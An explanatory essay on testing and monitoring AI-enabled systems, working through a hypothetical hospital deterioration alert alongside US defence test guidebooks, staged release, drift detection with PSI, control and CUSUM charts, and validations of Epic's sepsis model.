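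The US armed forces treat testing with operators as a separate kind of test. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing checks whether an Air Force system meets its technical specifications, while operational testing measures whether representative personnel can complete a mission with it in the environment where they will use it. The programme office writes thresholds and decision points into a test plan, and an aircraft system that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing.

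### Representative users and realistic work

Hospitals tend to try new software on staff who volunteer. Suppose the volunteers review 90% of the deteriorating patients who have an alert and 60% of those who don't. Over a year, they would find 720 patients with an alert and 120 without, or 840 in all. If the rest of the staff behave like the nurses in the earlier exercise, they would find only 580, fewer than with no software.

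The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to assess training with representative personnel rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked ("golden") crews. The hospital could draw names from the rota so that the sample includes agency nurses, night staff and people who dislike the software.

The guidebook also calls for tests under "operationally realistic workload spikes". On the ward, an alert might arrive while one nurse is off sick, another is admitting a patient and a relative is on the phone. Testers should find out whether users know the system's limits and can predict what it will do, for example by asking nurses whether the alert would fire for a patient who has had no blood test since Monday. They should also measure how well users understand the situation by some means other than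 asking them. The department adds that a test plan should not promise this measurement unless it is funded.

### Planting rare failures

The main reason to test with operators is to see how they respond when the system fails, but failures are rare in ordinary use. Suppose the hospital has 20 similar wards. The alert misses 200 deteriorating patients a year, so each ward averages about one miss every five weeks, and observing one ward for two weeks would probably show none.

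Testers therefore plant failures in simulated patients. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes failure path testing, in which testers deliberately feed a system invalid data or cut its network to see whether it recovers or at least fails safely. It also directs testers to check what happens when a person who is supposed to step in does not. The hospital did this by sending an alert to a nurse who had gone home.

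Too many planted failures spoil the test, because a nurse who meets one every ten minutes will watch more closely than she would on the ward. Testing many nurses with one failure each is better. Sixty nurses could each work a three-hour simulated shift in which the software works correctly for two hours and then gives no alert while one patient deteriorates. Other nurses would work a shift without a failure, so nobody could be sure that one was coming.

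### Setting the pass mark first

The hospital must decide before the test how many of the 60 nurses need to review the patient the alert missed. Staff without the software find 60% of deteriorating patients, so about 36 of the 60 nurses would review this one if they were as watchful as staff without it. In the earlier exercise, nurses reviewed only 30% of the patients the alert missed, which would be 18 of the 60.

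With a pass mark of 30, nurses whose true rate is 60% would fail about one time in 20, and nurses whose true rate is 30% would pass less than one time in a thousand. If the nurses being tested fail, the hospital changes the training, the screen or the staffing, and repeats the test with different nurses.

If the hospital sets the pass mark after seeing the result, a team with a launch date will find reasons to accept 27. It might say that the patient was unusually difficult or that the simulated ward was too noisy. Choosing the measure after seeing the results is just as bad. If a team tries five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, at least one will look good about 23% of the time.

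Some events should cause a system to fail testing, however good its average results are. For example, it should fail if the alert stops even once while the screen still looks normal.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose that in a trial 300 alerts all reach a nurse on duty. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the alerts are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ alerts is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

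$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 alerts and no failures, the limit is about 1%. The hospital sends 2,700 alerts a year, so as many as 27 a year could still fail after a trial with no failures. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 alerts without a failure, more than the hospital sends in a year. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

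Even these figures assume that the responses to the alerts are independent. If ten nurses received the 300 alerts and the danger is a bad habit that each nurse either has or lacks, the sample size is ten, not 300. If none of the ten has the habit, up to 26% of the whole staff could still have it.

The limit also holds only for the mix of conditions in the trial. If 30 of the 300 alerts came at night, the limit for nights alone is about 10%, and the trial sets no limit for a ward it didn't include. In its September guidebook, the Department of Defense points out that repeating the same test conditions shows little about how a system behaves in others. It estimates that weather, terrain, traffic and other factors could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations for an autonomous system. The department's February guidebook, citing the department's own AI office, says that current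 test methods rely on the assumption that a small number of test points can predict performance, and that this assumption is false for AI.

### Six stages of release

No single test can cover all this, so the hospital increases the alert's influence in stages and decides in advance what result would make it return the alert to an earlier stage.

Laboratory tests on stored records are cheap and can include a whole year's patients, so they are the best way to measure how often the model is right on each type of ward. They cannot show how the model performs on live data or what nurses do with its output. They can also make the model look better than it is. The Department of Defense warns that a system trained on unrepresentative data may look effective if the test data are unrealistic too.

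Simulation adds people to testing and lets testers create emergencies without endangering patients. Military testers combine three kinds of testing, according to the Department of Defense's September guidebook. Constructive testing models everything in software, virtual testing often puts real people into a simulated environment, and live testing uses real equipment in real places. The department recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding the others as the system matures. But a simulation contains only the difficulties its builders thought of, and participants know that no patient can die. The department admitted in February 2025 that simulations were not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions, and that those it had approved for conventional systems would probably need new approval.

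In shadow mode, the alert runs on live data, but ward staff cannot see its output. Three months across the hospital would cover about 5,000 patients, of whom 250 would deteriorate. The hospital learns whether data arrive in time and which patients the software and the nurses disagree about. The National Academies describe how some self-driving systems collect similar evidence by recording data when the AI and the driver disagree. The hospital also learns how many deteriorating patients nurses find without the alert, which is the baseline for every later comparison.

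Shadow mode provides no information about how staff will rely on alerts, because nobody can follow, ignore or grow complacent about an alert they never see. It also creates an ethical difficulty, because an analyst who sees a hidden alert for a patient nobody has reviewed has to speak up, and her phone call changes the result the hospital is trying to measure. Analysts can avoid this by looking at the output only after a delay, but an ethics committee should approve the delay beforehand.

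In a supervised pilot, nurses on two wards see the alerts and act on them while an extra nurse independently checks every patient. Observers can watch the nurses' first habits form and see where the alert interferes with other work. However, only about 25 patients on the two wards would deteriorate in three months. If the nurses found 15 of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 79%, so the pilot could detect only a very large effect. Staff may also be more careful while a colleague is checking their patients.

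The limited release runs without the extra nurse. Ten wards chosen at random use the alert for six months while the other ten continue without it. About 250 patients deteriorate in each group, and a difference of fewer than 22 in the number found could easily be due to chance. The real margin is somewhat wider because patients on the same ward share nurses. This is the first stage that shows nurses' ordinary habits, including whether they have stopped looking for deteriorating patients when there is no alert. Six months covers only half the year's seasons and may be too short for nurses' skills to fade.

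Only full release produces enough alerts to reveal very rare faults. A fault that affects one alert in 3,000 would then appear about once a year. No wards are left for comparison at that stage, so the hospital has to judge the alert's performance against limits it set using results from the earlier stages. The Department of Defense recommends releasing systems in phases and agreeing on performance thresholds for intervening after release.

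| Stage | Size of the test | Result that sends the alert back | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 20,000 stored records | It flags fewer than 75% of deteriorating patients on any type of ward | The vendor retrains it, or the hospital excludes that type of ward |
| Simulation | 60 nurses, one missed patient each | Fewer than 30 nurses review the patient | The hospital changes the training or screen and tests 60 other nurses |
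| Shadow mode | 5,000 patients | It flags fewer than 185 of about 250 who deteriorate, or stops without a warning | Laboratory tests on the live data that caused trouble |
| Supervised pilot | Two wards, three months | Staff skip the four-hourly checks, or do not notice that the alert has stopped | Another simulation |
| Limited release | Ten wards with the alert and ten without, six months | Wards with the alert find fewer than 22 more patients than the others | Another pilot, after changes |
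| Full release | All 20 wards | Performance crosses an agreed limit | Limited release again, or switching off |

### From a final test to continuous testing

The results of these stages are easiest to interpret if the software stays the same. If the vendor updates the model halfway through the limited release, the six months of results come from two different systems. The National Academies found that the Air Force's sharp division between developmental and operational testing had worked well for most of its weapons over 70 years but fails for AI. They considered it certain that a model in service will encounter conditions missing from its training data, so somebody has to keep testing and retraining it.

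In its September guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends continuous testing, which merges the separate test phases into one process that runs from early development into service. A single test team carries it out, and each test shapes the next. The department warns that contracts may not provide for such testing, that it becomes harder as systems grow, and that current policy does not always support it. It also concedes that it "may be optimistic" to assume that contractor testing, government testing and operator training will combine efficiently.

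The Army has gone furthest in putting the idea into practice. Gaydon and Barrett (2026), in *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign*, concede that testing costs too much and takes too long. Major General Patrick Gaydon commands the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC), and Christopher Barrett is a technical director there. They write that ATEC used to publish its final report too late to influence the design. Its evaluators now observe units during exercises the units had already planned. They brief their first results within seven days of an operational event and publish a full report within 60. They also use suitable data from vendors, laboratories and universities, which ATEC did not do before.

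Gaydon and Barrett's main example is SGT STOUT, an armoured vehicle with anti-aircraft missiles. The Army identified the need in 2018, and four units had early versions in 2022. ATEC's teams joined those units' exercises in 2024, ahead of a decision on full production planned for the 2026 fiscal year. Gaydon and Barrett say that initial fielding took four years instead of the seven to 15 it would once have taken. The example is good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of safety, because they do not say which defects the exercises found, and soldiers had the vehicle for about two years before the exercises they describe. They also do not present the vehicle as an AI system.

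### Trust and teaming in the guidebooks

Both guidebooks are advice for government test teams, and the September one states that it is not a directive. It also excludes decision aids that take no physical action, so a military version of the hospital alert would fall under the February one.

In its February guidebook, the Department of Defense's AI office advises testers to measure trust across operating conditions and compare it with how well the system performed in each. The office lists 13 human factors to test, from workload to users' awareness of the system's limits. It says researchers still need to develop new questionnaires for several of them. It knows of no ready-made measure for two factors, the quality of an AI's explanations and emergence, which means behaviour that arises only when several systems or people interact. The guidebook leaves the special problems of testing generative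 AI to later editions.

In September the Department of Defense distinguished trust, which varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. The department adjusts the test to the person's role. Where a person must approve each action, testers examine whether the interface helps that person decide well. Where a person only supervises, they examine whether the system alerts the supervisor and whether the supervisor responds effectively. Systems that run without supervision must stay within the intent of the person who gave the order. Testers should also cover handovers of control between the system and a person.

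The department admits that its models and measures of teamwork between people and autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature". Current methods use single-use test cases that cannot show how well a person and a machine work as partners, and there are few experienced operators to learn from. The department wants more than questionnaires, but DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes surveys as often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Both positions are reasonable for different measures, since people have to report their own frustration but testers can observe whether operators followed wrong advice.

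### Can continuous testers stay independent?

Testers who have spent two years suggesting improvements to a system will find it harder to report that it doesn't work. Vendors who supply data can choose what to hand over. Repeated testing also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing any one test, it will pass at least one of ten about 40% of the time.

The Army's reforms add to these worries. Gaydon and Barrett report that ATEC has merged its evaluation centre with its operational test command, so a programme that might once have received separate reports from both will get one. ATEC has also placed a test specialist in each of the Army's six acquisition offices to help plan the campaigns. It used to treat safety as a "binary gate" in its safety documents. The documents now describe the hazards and the remaining risk, and commanders decide what to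 accept. This gives commanders better information, but a fixed gate is most useful when the person making the decision is very eager to go ahead.

Gaydon and Barrett reply that ATEC keeps the rigour of an independent government assessment and that its evaluators still work for the Army, not the vendor. A late final test has weaknesses too. The money is gone by then and repairs are expensive, so the pressure to pass the system is greatest, and the next software update may replace the version that passed. The reply is convincing about timing, but on independence it offers only an assurance from the people who run the programme.

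An organisation can use the developers' help and still test a system independently. The vendor's engineers could help the hospital with its early simulations, while the clinical safety lead keeps back a set of scenarios the engineers have not seen. People who did not work on the alert would run those scenarios with new nurses before the limited release, and run fresh ones after any major update. They would use the pass mark from the test plan, and earlier good results would not count towards it.

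Independent checking also takes staff. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently oversees the services' operational tests, and in 2025 it was evaluating over 230 weapons systems, according to CBS News. In May of that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the previous staff as 94, so the order cut about half of them. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) compares the 30 civilians with 126 authorised civilian posts, a cut of about three-quarters.

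Hegseth said that a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said that the office's plans to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile defence system were at least part of the reason.

Former officials disagreed about the likely effect of the staff cut. Some said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. Others said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that weapons might reach the field faster, at the risk of losing critical independent oversight.

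A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). DOT&E had shortened its list of programmes to oversee, for several reasons. GAO concluded that the staff cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight, and that the halt of a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. Military Times reports that in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. The office's staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid tests the law requires. This is good evidence that fewer people are checking, but it does not show that an unsafe weapon has been fielded.

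DOT&E says it has kept its objectivity and independence. In its report, it also favours greatly reducing, if not eliminating, the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Combined testing increases the need for overseers who can check other people's data, but the office now has about half as many staff to do this.

Outsiders have also lost a way to judge the office's work. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), two members of Congress demanded to know in August 2026 why the office had taken its annual reports off its public website. The law requires the office to publish them, but readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said adversaries could use AI tools to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That risk may be real, but without the reports the public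 cannot compare the office's findings from before and after the cuts.

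## Detecting changes in the operating environment

Once all 20 wards use the alert, the hospital has to notice if drift makes the alert perform worse than it did in testing. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes an intensive care model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers then applied the model to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 of these later patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with the earlier group.

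### Three kinds of change

Let $X$ be the patient data the software reads and $Y$ be whether the patient deteriorates. Drift can change the mix of inputs $P(X)$, the share of patients who deteriorate $P(Y)$, or the relation between inputs and deterioration $P(Y \mid X)$.

Suppose a nearby hospital closes its unit for elderly patients and they come here instead. This changes the software's inputs. An 85-year-old with a given set of readings is as likely to deteriorate as before, but the software was trained on data from few 85-year-olds and may estimate their risk poorly.

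In a bad winter, the share of patients who deteriorate might rise from 5% to 8%, while their readings remain the same kind as before. If the alert still catches 80% of them and gives false alarms for 10% of the others, then over a year at that rate it would give 1,280 correct alerts and 1,840 false ones. Nurses would think the alert had improved, because about 41% of alerts would be right instead of 30%, but it would miss 320 deteriorating patients instead of 200.

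The relation between readings and outcomes changes when patients with the same readings start to have different outcomes. With a new infection, for example, patients might breathe normally until an hour before they collapse. Their readings would look like those of last year's healthy patients, but many more of them would deteriorate.

The three changes need different responses. For the elderly patients, the hospital has to test the alert on their records and perhaps have the vendor retrain it. For the bad winter, the hospital may only need more staff and a different alert threshold. With the new infection, the patterns the model learned are wrong, and the hospital may have to switch it off until the vendor has retrained it. The changes often happen together, because an epidemic can alter who comes to hospital, how many of them deteriorate and what their readings mean.

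### What the hospital can see at once

The hospital can check some figures the same day because they do not depend on what later happens to the patient. These include the number of patients with no recent blood result, the ages and readings the software receives, and the share of patients who get an alert. A jump in missing data is usually the most urgent change, since it often means a connection has broken.

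To compare this month's inputs with those in testing, the hospital can use the population stability index (PSI), a measure that banks use to check credit scores. It divides patients into bands and compares the share in each:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of patients in band $i$ during testing and $a_i$ is the share this month. Suppose the elderly patients have arrived from the other hospital.

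| Age | Share in testing | Share this month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 50 to 69 | 35% | 30% | 0.008 |
| 70 and over | 35% | 50% | 0.054 |

The total is about 0.10. By the usual rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large change, so this result is just high enough to justify a closer look.

The rule of thumb does not account for the number of patients. A single ward admits about 80 patients a month, and if the hospital splits them into ten bands, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.11. The PSI also does not show whether a change matters. It might rise because of a new mix of ages that makes no difference to the alert. The new infection could make the alert useless and leave the PSI at zero.

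Tracking alerts by ward also shows when a single ward has stopped getting them. Each ward gets about five alerts a fortnight. Across 20 wards, a ward would get none for a fortnight by chance about three times a year, which is rare enough for someone to check every case.

Monitoring more inputs produces more false alarms. If the hospital charts 30 inputs every day, and each chart has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm on any day, staff will investigate about 30 false alarms a year.

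### What has to wait for outcomes

The hospital can't measure how many deteriorating patients the alert catches until it knows who deteriorated. This takes time, because some patients are still on the ward at the end of the month and someone has to read the records of those who have left. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes prequential testing, which checks each prediction as its outcome arrives. The hospital then doesn't have to wait for an annual review, but it still has to wait for the outcomes. If it closes each month's figures 30 days after the month ends, a collapse in performance on June 1 will not appear until the end of July.

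The monthly count also varies by chance. About 83 patients deteriorate in an average month, and the alert normally catches 80% of them, or about 66. Some months it will catch 62 and others 70, with nothing wrong. Walter Shewhart developed the control chart in the 1920s to separate this kind of variation in factory production from real faults. The chart has a limit three standard deviations from the expected value, which engineers call three sigma. For $n$ cases and a normal catch rate $p$, the lower limit is

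$$np - 3\sqrt{np(1-p)} = 66.4 - 3\sqrt{83 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 55.5$$

The chart therefore signals when the alert catches 55 or fewer of the 83. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance about once in 35 years.

If the catch rate falls to 60%, the chart has about a 90% chance of signaling in the first month. A fall to 72% is much harder to detect. The alert then catches about 60 patients in a typical month, which is well above the limit, so the chart takes about seven months on average to signal. During that time, the alert misses about seven more patients a month than it used to.

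A chart for the whole hospital can also miss a failure on one ward. If the alert stops on one of the 20 wards, the overall catch rate falls only to 76%, and the chart takes about three years to signal. A chart for that ward alone would not help much, because only about four of its patients deteriorate each month. The fortnight without alerts is a much better sign of the failure, even though it doesn't measure outcomes.

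These calculations assume that cases are independent and that the normal rate is known. An outbreak makes monthly figures vary more than the formula allows. The 80% is also an estimate, based on only about 250 deteriorating patients in shadow mode, so the true rate could have been five percentage points higher or lower from the start.

### Adding up small shortfalls

A control chart looks at each month separately and forgets the months before. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total, so that several slightly bad months count together. If $m_t$ is the number of patients the alert misses in month $t$, the total is

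$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_t - 20)$$

The alert misses about 17 patients a month at a catch rate of 80% and about 23 at 72%, so 20 is roughly halfway between the two. In a normal month the total falls or stays at zero. After the catch rate declines, the total tends to climb, and the chart signals when it reaches a threshold, here 10.

| Month | Patients missed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| March | 17 | 0 |
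| April | 24 | 4 |
| May | 22 | 6 |
| June | 25 | 11 |

The CUSUM chart signals in June. The ordinary control chart, which needs 28 missed patients in one month, has not signalled at all.

| Chart | Average time to signal a fall to 72% | Chance of signalling a fall to 60% in the first month | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, 28 missed | 7 months | 90% | One in about 35 years |
| CUSUM, threshold 10 | 4 months | 80% | One in about 35 years |
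| CUSUM, threshold 6 | 2.5 months | 96% | One in about 5 years |

With a threshold of 10, the CUSUM chart detects the smaller fall about three months sooner without giving more false alarms, so the alert misses about 20 fewer patients before anyone notices the fall. However, the chart responds slightly more slowly to a sudden collapse. Lowering the threshold to 6 speeds up detection of both, but the hospital then gets a false alarm about every five years. That rate is manageable for one chart, but a hospital running 20 such charts would investigate about four false alarms a year, and staff might stop taking the charts seriously.

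The hospital has to choose the number 20 with a particular decline in mind, and recalculate it if the number of cases changes a lot. Otherwise the chart will go off in a bad winter, when the alert misses more patients only because there are more to miss.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Both charts depend on the hospital knowing afterwards which alerts were right, but it often can't tell once nurses act on them. If a nurse responds to an alert by calling a doctor, and treatment stops the patient from becoming dangerously ill, the record shows an alert for a patient who did not deteriorate, just as it would for a false alarm.

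If treatment rescues half of the 800 patients whom the alert correctly flags each year, the records will show 600 deteriorating patients, 400 with an alert and 200 without. The catch rate will appear to have fallen from 80% to 67%, and the share of alerts that are right from 30% to 15%, even though the software has not changed. If the hospital recalculates its control limit for 50 recorded cases a month, the chart will signal after three or four months on average. The hospital might then switch off an alert that keeps 400 patients a year from becoming dangerously ill.

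Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) demonstrate the effect by simulation in the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They took a published model, assumed that clinicians treated more of the patients it flagged, and changed some outcomes from bad to good. The unchanged model appeared to perform worse the more often clinicians intervened and the better the treatment worked.

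One remedy is to withhold some alerts at random and see what happens to those patients. If the hospital withheld 5% of its alerts, that would be 135 a year, about 40 of them for patients who were deteriorating. Staff find 60% of such patients without an alert, so they would miss about 16. After a year, the hospital would still know the share of correct alerts only to within about eight percentage points. Ansari and colleagues also point out that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once the tool is part of normal care.

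Another way to detect changes is to track deaths or transfers to intensive care instead of the model's accuracy. These outcomes matter more to patients, but they change for many reasons. A rise in deaths could come from a worse model, nurses who ignore it, a treatment that doesn't work or a severe flu season.

Ansari and colleagues prefer to estimate how many patients would have deteriorated without the alert. In the simplest case, the calculation is

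$$\text{catch rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{deteriorated without an alert}}{\text{deteriorated} + \text{prevented}} = 1 - \frac{200}{600 + 400} = 80\%$$

The number of cases prevented is the number of additional patients staff treat because of the alert, multiplied by the effect of treatment. If staff treat 1,000 more patients a year and treatment keeps 40% of them from deteriorating, the alert prevents 400 cases a year. If the hospital wrongly believes that treatment works for 20% of them, it will calculate a catch rate of 75%. In the researchers' simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, but the effect of treatment was known. A hospital has to estimate that effect from patients whom doctors chose to treat for reasons that may not be in the records.

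The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, which is doubtful on the ward. When the model wrongly gave no alert in the earlier exercise, nurses accepted this 70% of the time. If they check patients less often when there is no alert, those patients' outcomes change too. Still, the number of patients who deteriorate without an alert is the least distorted figure the hospital has, because staff did not rescue them in response to an alert. The hospital therefore has good reason to chart the number of missed patients instead of the share caught.

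### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis alert in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic had developed and validated the alert on 405,000 patient encounters.

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts because nurses complained that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts there and in three other health systems. Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

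A control chart might have detected the change before the nurses did. With the eight weeks before the first case as the baseline, the upper three-sigma limits are about 1,047 alerts a day and 10.3% of patients with an alert. The number of alerts stayed under its limit for three weeks because the hospitals were emptying. The share of patients with an alert crossed its limit in the second week, at 10.6%, and reached 15% in the third. These figures combine 24 hospitals, and one hospital's figures would vary more and need wider limits. But they show why the hospital should chart the share of patients with an alert as well as the total number of alerts.

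It is unclear from the counts what kind of change took place. Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to cancelled operations, which left sicker patients in the beds. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* instead reports a change in how fever relates to bacterial sepsis, which is plausible because COVID-19 also causes fever. Both explanations could be true. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and they note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive during staff shortages.

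The model's accuracy became a public issue the next year, when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested it on 38,455 Michigan hospitalizations. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic's documentation and other reports gave 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan's chosen threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that the model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations.

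The patients in this validation came to Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, so the pandemic did not affect the result. Drift monitoring detects decline from a baseline, so it cannot show that a model was poor from the start. If the hospital had started a control chart in 2019 with its own results as the baseline, the chart would have shown a steady catch rate of about 33% and no cause for concern.

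The two sets of figures differed partly because they used different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The first version of Epic's tool also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. An alert that follows such an order is less useful because somebody already suspects an infection.

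In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own records. By Epic's figures, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Three validations appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems where the alert was live. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the model at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing its alerts to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the version without local training at the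 Tufts hospitals near Boston.

| Validation | Version | AUC per hospital stay | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Locally tuned, live | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Locally trained, silent | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Not local, silent | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. At the four health systems, the old one scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues also left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic says the model is unreliable then. These patients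 made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the catch rate from 60% to about 42%.

The way evaluators score predictions affects the result just as much. Tuttle and colleagues usually used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, and got an AUC of 0.86. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, the AUC was 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct. They then muted further alerts for eight hours after each one, which hospitals often do to avoid overloading staff. The AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms had silenced later, correct ones. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, but a hospital that does this should test the model with muting switched on.

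Mass General Brigham's results depend on the definition of sepsis. Of 198,494 encounters, 5,832 count as sepsis under the definition common in research and 2,366 under one based on the rules for US hospital quality reports. The AUC was 0.89 under the first definition and 0.94 under the second. If a hospital changed definitions halfway through a year, its charts would show a large change even if its patients had stayed the same. Dutta and colleagues also checked performance week by week and found no drift, though they followed the model for less than six months.

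At the four health systems, the live alerts could have distorted the outcomes in the model's favour. The research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders helps create the diagnosis it predicted. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the old version had already been sending alerts and the sepsis rate did not change after the new version arrived. Treatment prompted by an alert can make a model look worse, by preventing the outcome, or better, by becoming part of the outcome's definition. The hospital has to work out which applies to its own records before it trusts a chart of the model's performance.

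### What to write down for each monitor

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) covers AI that acts by itself in supply chains, hospitals and power grids. It proposes tying each safety requirement to a measurable signal, an action agreed in advance and a named person who takes over. It treats the threshold for acting on a signal as a compromise between missed problems, false alarms, delay and the work of checking. For the hospital, each monitor also needs a deadline and the assumption it tests, taken from the hazard analysis list.

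| Assumption | Signal | Threshold | Response and deadline | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results reach the software | Share of patients without a recent result, every hour | Twice the usual share | Screens show a warning at once, and extra rounds start within 30 minutes | Head of IT |
| The alert works on every ward | Alerts per ward | None for 14 days | A test with a made-up patient the same day | Ward manager |
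| Patients resemble those in testing | PSI for age and main readings, every month | 0.1 | A check of the alert on the groups that have grown, within two weeks | Clinical safety lead |
| About one patient in 20 deteriorates | Number of cases per quarter | Fewer than 204 or more than 296 | New estimates of correct and missed alerts within a week | Clinical safety lead |
| The alert catches 80% of cases | CUSUM of missed patients, every month | 10 | A review of the missed patients' records within two weeks, then a return to limited release if nobody can explain them | Clinical safety lead |

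The range for the number of cases is three standard deviations either side of the expected 250. Some published plans are less exact. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, gives an example in which the hospital reviews the model every quarter and tests it again if the share of cases shifts by more than 10%. If this is a relative change, the threshold is 25 cases above or below the expected number, and chance alone would trigger a retest about once every two and a half years. A rise from 5% to 14% would not trigger a retest if the 10% means ten percentage points.

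The deadlines should reflect how much harm a delay could do. If the catch rate has fallen to 72%, spending two weeks reading records means about three more missed patients, which the hospital may accept. If the blood results have stopped arriving, waiting two weeks would be reckless.

Finding drift is often easier than acting on it. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) of the train maker Alstom write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that engineers already have many ways to detect changed data. Retraining the model is slow and expensive, because engineers then have to revise its conditions of use as well. The hospital therefore needs a response it can use while it waits for the vendor. A US defence checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, calls for procedures to deactivate a system or return it to an earlier version, and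 for conditions that retire it automatically. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the trouble, but not if the cause is a new infection, because the older model was not trained on it either.

### How monitors fail

A monitor is also software that depends on other systems, and it can fail. If the program that counts missed patients loses its link to the records, it will count none, and the chart will show a false improvement. The hospital should treat an implausibly low monthly count as a fault in the monitor until someone has checked. Bad data can also cause errors in both the alert and the monitor, for example when the records system assigns results to the wrong patients.

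A slow decline is hard to detect against a moving baseline. Suppose the alert's catch rate starts at 80% and falls by half a percentage point a month, and the hospital compares each month with the average of the previous six. The difference is always less than two points, or about one and a half patients, so the chart is very unlikely to signal, even though the catch rate falls to 68% after two years. The baseline should stay fixed at the tested performance until the hospital tests the alert again.

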